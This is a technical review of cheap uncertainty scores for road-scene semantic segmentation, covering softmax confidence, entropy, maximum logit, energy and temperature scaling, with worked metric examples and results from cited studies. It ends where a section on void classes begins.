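# Softmax confidence, void classes and distillation as uncertainty estimates for road-scene segmentation

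## What an uncertainty score is for and how it is measured

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of classes. In a driving system, the image comes from a camera on the car, and the classes include road, car, person, building and sky. The rest of the system uses the resulting map of the scene to work out where the car can go. Even a good network mislabels some pixels on every drive, and the map doesn't show which ones. Engineers therefore want a second output, an uncertainty score for each pixel that is higher where the predicted label should be trusted less.

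The best-known ways of computing an uncertainty score are slow because they run the network many times or train several networks. Three faster methods need about one run. Softmax confidence is the probability that the network's last layer gives to the predicted class. A void class is an extra output class, trained on pixels that belong to none of the named classes. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another network or group of networks, the teacher. Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021), in *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared all three on CamVid, a small road dataset.

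*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes CamVid as ten minutes of video from Cambridge, with labels for over 700 frames. It also introduces Cityscapes, the larger dataset on which most later work rests. Cityscapes covers 50 cities, most of them German, with 5,000 finely labelled images and 30 classes, of which 19 count in the scoring. The team deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain or snow. Annotators labelled pixels "void" where the right class was unclear, and those pixels are excluded from both training and evaluation. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% excluding void ones, so a few of the "mistakes" that an uncertainty score ought to find are disagreements between annotators.

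The network can only choose a label from its fixed list of classes. For each pixel, the last layer computes one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the largest number becomes the label. The numbers add up to 1 even when the pixel shows something outside the list, such as an antelope, so the network still gives it one of the listed labels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene with a tiger pasted into it, which a leading network of the time labelled "person" with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as hazards that a car may meet without any example in its training data.

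### Two jobs for one number

Error detection uses the score to find pixels that the network has mislabelled even though the right class was on its list. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes a fatal crash in May 2016 in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Unknown-object detection uses the score to find pixels of objects outside the training classes, such as the tiger, for which every available label would have been wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats the two problems together and proposes one baseline for both, the softmax probability of the predicted class. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means unlike the training data, either because an object is unknown or because the whole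 scene looks different.

In practice, researchers test error detection and unknown-object detection on almost separate sets of pixels, even though a tiger labelled "person" is also an error. A test of error detection on Cityscapes skips the void pixels and covers only the 19 known classes, while a test of unknown-object detection counts only the pixels that fit none of those classes as positives. Ordinary errors often occur along outlines and on distant things, whereas an unknown object can be a solid patch in the middle of the lane. A score that marks the edge of every parked car as uncertain could therefore detect errors fairly well but be nearly useless for finding unknown objects.

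### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The two jobs reflect a distinction between causes of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a model may be uncertain about a deer on the road because no training image contained one, and adding enough labelled deer would fix this. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. If glare from low sun hides a stretch of kerb, more training images will not make it visible. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of driving perception, lists fog, rain, occlusion, distance and a blocked sensor as other aleatoric causes.

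Error detection needs a score that responds to both glare and scarce training data, because either can cause ordinary errors. Unknown-object detection mainly needs a score that responds to epistemic uncertainty. For this task, a strong response to glare or blurry outlines only produces false alarms.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires estimating how much a prediction depends on chance details of training. Two methods have become standard. One is MC (Monte Carlo) dropout, which builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In MC dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different units missing each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, built a road-scene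 version with only four dropout layers, each switching off half its units. They placed these layers in the middle of the network because dropout after every layer made training prohibitively slow.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the whole dataset, each starting from different random weights. The prediction is the average of their outputs, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty.

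From either method, one can compute the same two quantities. Let pₜ(c) be the probability of class c for one pixel in run t, out of T runs (or T networks), and let p̄(c) be the average of pₜ(c) over the runs. The predictive entropy is

H = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c), summed over the classes c.

It is zero when the averaged prediction puts everything on one class and largest when it spreads evenly. The mutual information is

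I = H − (1/T) Σ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(c) log pₜ(c) is the entropy of run t alone.

In the standard reading, H is the total uncertainty, the average of the Hₜ is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, I, is the epistemic part. Take a pixel with two possible classes and two runs. If both runs return 50% road and 50% pavement, the average is 50–50, so H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Each run alone also has entropy 0.69, so I is zero, because both runs give the same ambiguous prediction. If one run returns 99% road and the other 99% pavement, the average is again 50–50 and H is again 0.69, but each run alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so I is 0.64. Each run is confident, but they predict different classes. With a single run, T = 1, and I is zero for every pixel. This is a real limitation for any low-compute method that works from one ordinary prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection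 in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) likewise criticizes softmax outputs for conflating the two kinds of uncertainty.

The experiment that popularised the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separates the two only partly. Kendall and Gal trained a network on CamVid road scenes and found high aleatoric uncertainty along object boundaries and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high on visually difficult pixels, including a footpath that the network failed to segment. When they cut the training set to a quarter, their epistemic measure, the variance of the logits over dropout runs, rose from 1.36 to 1.96 (in thousandths), while the aleatoric measure barely changed. When they tested the CamVid network on indoor scenes, the epistemic measure rose to 11.8. The aleatoric measure also more than doubled in that test, from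 0.111 to 0.264, although they concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

Later work is more critical of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *ValUES* (2024), a test framework for segmentation, found that the separation works on simulated data but does not necessarily carry over to real images. Part of that simulation randomly flipped labels on street scenes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) objects that this is a poor substitute for real ambiguity, because a simple hand-coded output layer could capture it perfectly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the entropy-based quantities can be poor estimators of what people take them to measure. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reviews the problem of collapse, in which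 measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as networks grow, even where gaps in the training data remain. The two terms are still useful for describing why a label is wrong, but a heat map labelled "epistemic" calls for more caution.

### What "cheap" means

A forward pass is one run of an image through the network. Kendall and Gal reported 150 milliseconds for one pass at 640 × 480 pixels on a graphics card of the time, and up to a fifty-fold slow-down for 50 dropout passes. At that rate an image takes up to 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 metres. Chips have become much faster since, but fifty passes still take about fifty times as much computation as one. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training. In May 2026, *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* still listed the demands that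 repeated inference and multiple models place on small on-board computers as a drawback.

"Cheap" here means taking about one forward pass, with some tolerance. The CamVid comparison measured methods against 50 dropout passes and included an observer network, a second network trained only to judge where the main network's output is unreliable. The observer needed about as much computation as two passes and ran 20 times faster than the 50 dropout passes.

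Ensembles and MC dropout are useful baselines, but they do not always outperform softmax confidence. *ValUES* found ensembles the most robust choice across its tasks, but in one of the two road-obstacle rankings that Shoeb and colleagues compiled, both MC dropout and an ensemble ranked below plain softmax confidence. Whether running more passes gives a better score depends on the task and the measure.

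### Precision, recall and coverage

Predicted labels and uncertainty scores need separate quality measures. The usual measure for labels is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it misses. mIoU is the mean of these values over classes. Each class counts equally, however few pixels it covers, so mIoU is typically well below pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly.

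The natural way to test an uncertainty score is to set a threshold and accept every pixel that scores below it. Precision is the share of accepted pixels that the network labelled correctly. Recall is the share of correctly labelled pixels that are accepted, and coverage is the share of all pixels that are accepted. The network labelled eight of the ten pixels below correctly. They are ranked from least to most uncertain, and each row gives the three measures if one accepts every pixel down to that row.

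| Rank | Uncertainty score | Label correct? | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | yes | 10% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.03 | yes | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.05 | yes | 30% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.08 | yes | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.11 | yes | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 0.19 | no | 60% | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 0.24 | yes | 70% | 85.7% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.37 | no | 80% | 75% | 75% |
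| 9 | 0.45 | yes | 90% | 77.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0.61 | yes | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Suppose the system requires a precision of at least 85%. Precision dips under that at the sixth pixel, recovers at the seventh and never gets back there afterwards, so the lowest workable cut is after the seventh. Recall at 85% precision is therefore 75%: six of the eight correct pixels. Coverage at the same cut is 70%. The two differ because they divide by different totals, and a short identity connects them:

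recall = precision × coverage ÷ accuracy

In the table, 0.857 × 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The identity holds because precision × coverage is the share of all pixels that are accepted and correct. Dividing that by accuracy, the share of all pixels that are correct, gives the share of correct pixels that are accepted.

The main measure in the CamVid comparison is recall at 95% precision, and softmax confidence reached 81.0%. This means the system could accept 81% of the correctly labelled pixels, not 81% of the image. If the network labels 85% of pixels correctly (an assumed figure, for illustration), coverage, the share of all pixels accepted, is 0.81 × 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 72%. Besnier and colleagues at one point describe recall as the proportion of samples deemed certain, which is, strictly speaking, coverage.

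The identity also limits the share of pixels a score can accept. At 85% accuracy and 95% precision, even a perfect score could accept at most 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 89%, of the pixels. A network that labels 95% of pixels correctly gets 100% recall with any score, because accepting every pixel already meets the precision target. Recall at 95% precision therefore depends partly on how accurately the network labels pixels, and comparisons between scores are clearest when all the scores come from the same network.

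### Average precision and the level of chance

Researchers often want a summary over all thresholds rather than a result at one chosen threshold, such as 95%. Average precision (AP), also written AuPR or AuPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. One can compute it by averaging the precision at each positive in the ranking. For the table, with correct pixels as the positives, AP is 93%.

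One could also treat the wrong pixels as the positives and start from the uncertain end, to measure how well the score finds errors. The first error then comes third (precision 1/3) and the second comes fifth (2/5), so the same ranking of the same ten pixels has an AP of 37%. An AP in error detection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pixels count as positives. In the CamVid comparison, they are the correct pixels. In unknown-object detection, they are the pixels of unknown objects, so precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to such an object, and recall is the share of such pixels that the system flags.

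Interpreting AP also requires knowing its chance level, which is the AP of a random score. If every pixel gets a random score, the pixels selected at any threshold contain the same proportion of positives as the whole test set. Precision therefore stays at that proportion, and on a large set of pixels AP equals it. (With only ten pixels, luck pushes AP higher.) When correct pixels are the positives and accuracy is 85%, a random score gets an AP of 85, so an AP of 95 is only ten points better than chance.

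Small obstacles are the opposite case. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) published two test sets with very different shares of positive pixels. In the first, unusual objects can appear anywhere in the scene and cover 13.83% of all pixels, so after void pixels are removed, chance level is an AP of about 14. In the second, obstacles on the road ahead cover 0.12%, and chance level is about 0.3. An AP of 10 would therefore be worse than random on the first set but more than thirty times chance level on the second.

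Different base rates can even reverse a ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With errors as positives, the AP was 43 on CIFAR-10 and 62 on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-10 classifier had far fewer errors to find, because it misclassified only 5% of images, against 21% for the other. AUROC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, was higher on CIFAR-10, at 93 against 87. A random score has an AUROC of 50 whatever the share of positives. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes more generally that a model's AP for finding errors can rise because it detects them better or simply because it makes more of them.

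AUROC can be useful for comparing networks with different error rates. But when unknown objects fill a tiny fraction of the image, it can be high even though false alarms far outnumber true detections. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP for this reason, and Shoeb and colleagues also prefer AP.

### False alarms and calibration

AP averages over all thresholds, including many that no driving system would use, while FPR95 uses a single strict one. FPR95 is the percentage of normal pixels flagged by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels. Lower is better, and a random score gets 95. A few hard pixels of a half-hidden object can force the threshold down for the whole test set, which is arguably right for safety. However, all these measures count pixels, so a large object near the car outweighs a small one further off. Shoeb and colleagues therefore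 also report component-level measures, which treat each connected region as one item and measure how well the flagged area overlaps it.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated network, 70% of the pixels with 70% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of pixels grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of pixels. A low error is desirable but not sufficient. A network that is right on 85% of pixels and reports 85% confidence on every one has zero calibration error, but its confidence does not distinguish correct pixels from wrong ones. Mukhoti and Gal add that temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, can make an ordinary network and a dropout network equally well calibrated, so the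 measure cannot show which network's uncertainty better indicates when its predictions are guesses.

### The same networks on both jobs

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the MUAD driving dataset, with the same kind of network throughout, and reported all of these properties. This report adds the ceiling column, which is accuracy divided by 0.95, as above.

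| Method | Pixel accuracy | Coverage at 95% precision | Ceiling on that coverage | Calibration error | FPR95, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, one pass | 93.59% | 96.84% | 98.5% | 0.51% | 57.20% |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 92.62% | 94.32% | 97.5% | 1.52% | 49.32% |
| Deep ensemble, 4 networks | 94.29% | 98.53% | 99.3% | 1.58% | 51.40% |

The single network handles ordinary errors well. It can accept almost 97% of pixels at 95% precision, which by the identity is a recall of about 98%. With unknown objects, however, it flags more than half of all normal pixels before it catches 95% of the unknown ones. MC dropout does worse than the single network on ordinary errors but better on unknown objects. The ensemble does better on both, though some of its lead in coverage comes from more accurate labels, since its ceiling is also higher. It detects errors better than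 the single network even though its calibration is three times worse, which Lafage and colleagues attribute to data augmentation during training.

Results from one type of network on one dataset are weak evidence, and a broader study suggests that such results do not generalise well. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, compared a single pass with 38 ways of combining several predictions, across real and simulated street scenes and three sizes and types of network. They scored whole images instead of pixels. In panoptic segmentation, which also separates one car from the next, combining predictions was sometimes worse than the single pass at finding faulty images. It often improved the detection of images with an unknown object by more than ten per cent. No combination of dataset and network gave a repeatable advantage, and absolute performance collapsed when they trained on one dataset and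 tested on the other. Smith and Ferrie advise practitioners to start with the single pass, in a setting where nothing critical depends on it.

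## Softmax confidence: reading uncertainty from the class probabilities

A segmentation network already computes class probabilities for every pixel, so an uncertainty score based on them needs no retraining, no extra output and almost no time beyond the forward pass. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the top probability as their baseline after finding that, in image, text and speech classifiers, it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. They also warned that it can be misleading when read as the chance that the label is right. Their baseline uses it only to rank inputs, treating those with a lower top probability as more suspect.

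### From logits to scores

Write z(c) for the logit of class c at one pixel. The softmax probabilities are then:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k), summed over all classes k.

The table below defines four scores. A higher score means the label is less trustworthy, so the maximum logit is negated. The last three columns give the scores for three pixels in a network with three classes: road, pavement and building.

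| Score | Formula | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (14, 11, 10) | Logits (8, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum probability | 1 − max p(c) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(c) log p(c) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Maximum logit, negated | −max z(c) | −4 | −14 | −8 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp z(c) | −4.07 | −14.07 | −8.00 |

For the first pixel, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, so the probability of road is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or about 0.94. The second pixel's logits are all ten higher. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probability of road is again about 0.94. The third pixel's logits are double those of the first, which raises the probability of road to about 0.997.

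Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits. Taking logarithms makes the cancellation visible:

log max p(c) = max z(c) − log Σ exp z(k)

For the first pixel this is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94. Raising every logit by ten adds ten to both terms on the right, so their difference stays the same. Softmax confidence therefore depends only on how far the top class's logit is above those of the other classes on the list. If low logits mean that a pixel doesn't resemble any of the classes much, then the first pixel is a weak match for road and the second a strong one, but their softmax confidence is identical.

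Entropy also starts from the probabilities, so it has the same blind spot, but it uses the whole distribution rather than only the maximum. Suppose a network with 19 classes gives road 50% at two pixels. At the first, pavement gets the other 50%, and at the second, the remaining 18 classes share it equally. One minus the maximum probability is 0.5 for both, while the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 2.14 for the second. This extra information seems to help a little with unknown objects. On the test sets of Blum and colleagues, entropy beat maximum probability by one to six points of AP.

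### Why the score finds ordinary mistakes

Networks learn their probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y) for a training pixel with true class y. Suppose that, among training pixels the network cannot tell apart, 60% are labelled "pavement" and 40% "road". The average loss over these pixels is lowest when the network gives each one a probability of 60% for pavement and 40% for road. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards reflecting any ambiguity in the training images.

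Most ordinary errors come from ambiguities of this kind. Along the outline of a parked car, the features at a pixel mix the car with whatever lies behind it, so the logits for the two classes are close. Distant trucks and buses look alike, and so do walls and the sides of buildings. The correct class is one the network can predict, and it is usually the runner-up, so the gap between the top two classes is the right thing to measure.

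On CamVid, maximum softmax probability detects errors about as well as the entropy of the average prediction over 100 dropout passes, which takes a hundred times the computation. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two on SegNet, a standard segmentation network of the 2010s, with 11 classes. With errors as the positives, maximum probability reached an AP of 48.5 and an AUROC of 84.4, while the entropy reached 49.4 and 84.6.

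Blum and colleagues found much the same on a harder mixture of foggy and unfamiliar road scenes, where a random score would get an AP of 38.9 for finding errors. Maximum probability got 67.4 and entropy 68.4. A dropout network got 73.8, but it also labelled the scenes much worse (30.3% mIoU against 45.5%), which by itself tends to raise the AP. Their other measure, the largest gap over all thresholds between the share of errors caught and the share of correct pixels flagged, doesn't depend on how common errors are. The plain softmax score did slightly better on this measure than the dropout network, at 43.6 against 41.6.

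An AP below 50 means that many errors are still mixed in with correct pixels. Corbière traces this to the definition of softmax confidence as the largest class probability, which belongs to a wrong class when the network is wrong. A correct pixel with 65% on the right class and a misclassified pixel with 65% on a wrong class get the same confidence and the same entropy.

The probability of the *true* class would separate correct labels from wrong ones. If it exceeds one half, the label is right, and if it is below 1/K in a network with K classes, the label is wrong. The true class is unknown on the road, so Corbière trained a small observer network to estimate this probability from the main network's features. On CamVid, this raised the AP from 48.5 to 50.5. The small gain suggests that, on ordinary errors, a better single-pass score could not extract much more from the same features.

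### Why confidence can be high on unknown objects

The argument about ambiguity applies only to pixels like those in the training set. If no training image contains a deer, deer pixels contribute nothing to the loss, so training does not directly constrain the probabilities the network assigns to them.

Training raises confidence in general. For example, a network that gives a training pixel the logits (4, 1, 0), where the first class is the true one, already labels it correctly, with a loss of 0.066. Doubling the logits to (8, 2, 0) leaves the label unchanged but cuts the loss to 0.003. Guo and colleagues describe how, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Nothing limits the larger logits to familiar inputs.

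Experiments by Guo and colleagues in 2017 made overconfidence a standard topic. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Calibration error grew with depth and width. It was also higher with batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training) and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

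In the same study, the test error of a 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its cross-entropy loss on the test images rose. Its predicted labels became more accurate as its probabilities got worse, so choosing the network with the most accurate labels may mean choosing one with poor probabilities.

A theorem explains part of what happens far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

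z(x) = Vx + a, with a different matrix V and vector a in each region.

When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because there are only finitely many regions. From there on, the logit of class k is α(Vx)ₖ + aₖ, a straight line in α. If one class has a larger slope than all the others, its lead grows without limit and its confidence tends to 1. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

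The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, which would give two classes the same slope. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it in all the outer regions. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling. The attention layers of transformers are not piecewise linear, so the result does not apply to them.

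A third condition, that the inputs can grow without limit, matters more for cameras. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image can only be scaled up so far, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A deer on the road is also unfamiliar in a different sense, because its pixel values are ordinary and only their arrangement is new. The theorem shows that confidence isn't guaranteed to fall with distance from the training data, but it doesn't prove that a road-scene network will be confident about a deer. The evidence for that comes from tests, such as one in which a leading network labelled a tiger "person".

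High confidence far from the training data comes from combining softmax with logits that keep growing, not from softmax alone. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits shrink towards zero with distance from stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. Their remedy was to train for low confidence on noise images, which is similar to training for high entropy on unknown pixels.

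### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax:

p(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. At T = 2 the logits (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94, and (8, 2, 0) give 0.94 instead of 0.997. If the network is right on 74% of held-out pixels with the first set of logits and 94% of those with the second, then T = 2 is the right value. Engineers choose T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on a validation set, with the network's weights fixed.

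Guo and colleagues found this single number surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, often better than methods with many parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective way of calibrating a network after training. It also doesn't change the predicted labels, because dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest.

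The repair improves average calibration on data like the validation set. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test images come from the same distribution, which does not hold when there is fog or an unknown object. A network can also be well calibrated on known classes but poor at detecting unknown ones, as with the single network on MUAD in section 1.

Temperature scaling also does little to the *ranking* of pixels, which is all that AP, FPR95 and recall at 95% precision depend on. With two classes the ranking cannot change at all, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by T keeps the gaps in order. Corbière says without qualification that the ranking stays the same, but with more than two classes this isn't strictly true. Consider two pixels in a 19-class network:

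- At pixel A, one class is 2 units below the top class and the other 17 are 20 units below.
- At pixel B, all 18 other classes are 5 units below the top class.

At T = 1, A and B have confidences of 0.88 and 0.89, so B ranks as slightly safer. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.40, so A ranks as much safer. The ranking changes because raising the temperature adds more probability to many weak alternatives combined than to one strong alternative.

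Reversals like this seem too rare, or too evenly split between good and bad, to matter much in practice. Corbière plotted a photo classifier's confidences after temperature scaling and found less overconfidence, but the confidences of errors and correct predictions still overlapped heavily. Blum and colleagues tried temperature scaling on unknown objects in road scenes and reported that it "did not improve much" on maximum probability. They gave no figures for these early experiments and did not pursue the method. They had planned to combine it with a small adjustment of the input image, as an earlier method for photographs does, but their network was too large for the graphics card's memory.

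Hein and colleagues likewise point out that, under their theorem, no fixed temperature T stops confidence from rising with α. If the lead of the top class grows in proportion to α, dividing it by T only means that α must be T times as large to reach the same confidence.

### Scores that keep the level of the logits

The maximum logit and the energy avoid the cancellation by skipping the division. The sum of exponentials is between one and K times its largest term, so the two scores differ by at most log K, which is 2.9 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. They are nearly equal when one class dominates, as in the table.

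Energy is attractive for detecting unknown objects because exp z(c) can be read as proportional to the probability of seeing this input together with class c. Summing over the classes then gives a quantity proportional to the probability of the input itself, so high energy would mark a rare input. But ordinary training does not fit this sum, because adding ten to every logit of a pixel changes neither its probabilities nor its loss. Any link between the overall level of the logits and the input's familiarity is a by-product of how the network builds its features. Plausibly, the last layer compares a pixel's features with a template for each class, and features that match no template produce low logits for every class.

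Research on object recognition gives this some support. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) plotted the outputs of networks that recognise pedestrians, cars and cyclists in two driving datasets. The softmax values clustered near 0 and 1, including for some wrong predictions, while the logits were spread much more smoothly. Melotti and colleagues proposed replacing the softmax layer with one that models how the logits of each class are distributed in the training data.

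In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues tested simple scores on a modern segmentation network that reached 83% mIoU on Cityscapes. Its encoder was DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. They used two datasets of real road obstacles. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 images that look quite unlike Cityscapes, including some taken at night or in snow. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043 images from the same kind of camera and the same region as Cityscapes. The F1 column summarises how well the flagged regions match whole obstacles, and higher values are better.

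| Test set | Score | AP | FPR95 | F1 for whole obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | Maximum logit | 42.73 | 4.26 | 21.89 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | Softmax entropy | 42.73 | 4.27 | 15.04 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Maximum logit | 60.19 | 12.88 | 41.32 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Softmax entropy | 36.87 | 14.86 | 30.37 |

On LostAndFound, the maximum logit leads by 23 points in AP. On the other set, the two APs are identical to two decimal places. That is very unlikely for two different rankings of millions of pixels, and the F1 values in the same rows differ by almost seven points, so one of the APs may have been copied by mistake. Shoeb and colleagues also write that the maximum logit significantly outperforms maximum softmax probability, but they give no figures for maximum softmax probability on this encoder and don't report energy as a separate score.

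Even the better score is far from usable on its own. Obstacles make up roughly 0.3% of the evaluated pixels in the SegmentMeIfYouCan set. At the threshold that detects 95% of them, the false-alarm rate is 4.26%, or about fifteen wrongly flagged pixels for every obstacle pixel detected. Training the same network to give high entropy on pasted-in objects raised the AP to 81.5 on this set and 85.4 on LostAndFound, but lowered mIoU by about two points. The architecture and the formula for the score therefore matter less than whether the training included unknown objects.

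The maximum logit, however, can miss a near tie between two classes. A pixel on the edge of a car with the logits (14, 13.9, 0) has a top probability of only 0.52, so softmax confidence correctly marks its label as uncertain. Yet its maximum logit is as high as that of the second pixel in the worked example, whose label was fairly safe. A driving system that needs to detect both errors and unknown objects has a reason to compute both kinds of score, which takes very little extra computation.

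### Comparisons with newer methods in 2026

Softmax scores use only the network's last layer, and recent work looks for uncertainty further back. Stevens, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026), in *RADMI*, work with the decoder, the second half of a segmentation network, which turns coarse features back into a full-size label map. Their method takes the activations of two consecutive decoder layers in a small window around each pixel and measures how well one set predicts the other. It treats the two sets, A and B, as jointly Gaussian, so that their mutual information has a simple formula:

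I(A; B) = ½ log( |Σ_A| |Σ_B| / |Σ| )

Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of each set, Σ is the covariance matrix of both sets together, and the bars denote determinants. (In Section 1, mutual information referred to a different quantity, the disagreement between runs.) The final score averages these values over all pairs of layers, with more weight on the finer ones. Stevens and colleagues observed that the values rise at class boundaries, where the decoder combines conflicting information from the two sides.

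The tests used images of rock layers from seismic surveys, not road scenes. The table shows how well each score agreed with the actual errors and with the entropy of an ensemble of 30 networks. Pearson correlation measures agreement in the values, and Spearman correlation in the ranking of pixels.

| Score | Forward passes | Errors: Pearson | Errors: Spearman | Ensemble: Pearson | Ensemble: Spearman |
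|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum probability | 1 | 0.467 | 0.297 | 0.571 | 0.239 |
| Softmax entropy | 1 | 0.493 | 0.291 | 0.605 | 0.230 |
| RADMI | 1 | 0.543 | 0.496 | 0.674 | 0.559 |
| MC dropout | 20 | 0.467 | 0.382 | 0.639 | 0.273 |
| Deep ensemble | 30 | 0.715 | 0.568 | – | – |

The two softmax scores correlate moderately with the errors in value but poorly in rank. In the heat maps they spread over large parts of the image, whereas the ensemble's uncertainty concentrates near the boundaries. RADMI does better on both counts in a single pass, so the hidden layers of this network contained information about errors that was missing from its final probabilities. Whether this holds for street scenes is an open question. The test also did not assess unknown objects, and a score that responds to boundaries could easily miss the middle of a large object.

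The U-SEG study by Smith and Ferrie used street scenes. For each dataset and network, its baseline was the best of six measures computed from a single pass, including maximum softmax probability and entropy. The methods that combine several predictions also got their best measure. An engineer has to choose a measure before seeing the results, so both the baseline and these methods would probably do somewhat worse in use.

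The best measure for finding badly segmented images depended on the task. Entropy was best in panoptic segmentation. In semantic segmentation, a makeshift combination of softmax confidence and the network's confidence in its object outlines roughly tied for best with the average entropy of the separate predictions. DINOv2 gave no general advantage here. Smith and Ferrie could not get it above 75.2% mIoU on Cityscapes, while a much older type of encoder reached 77.4%, so the good results of Shoeb and colleagues depend on more than the choice of encoder.

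For finding images with an unknown object, the clear leader was the mutual information between several predictions, which a single ordinary pass cannot supply.

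## The void class: teaching the network a label for everything else

An obvious way to handle unknown objects is to add a void class, a label that means "none of these". The road datasets Cityscapes and CamVid already contain pixels to train it on, because their annotators left part of almost every image outside the named classes.

### What annotators mark as void

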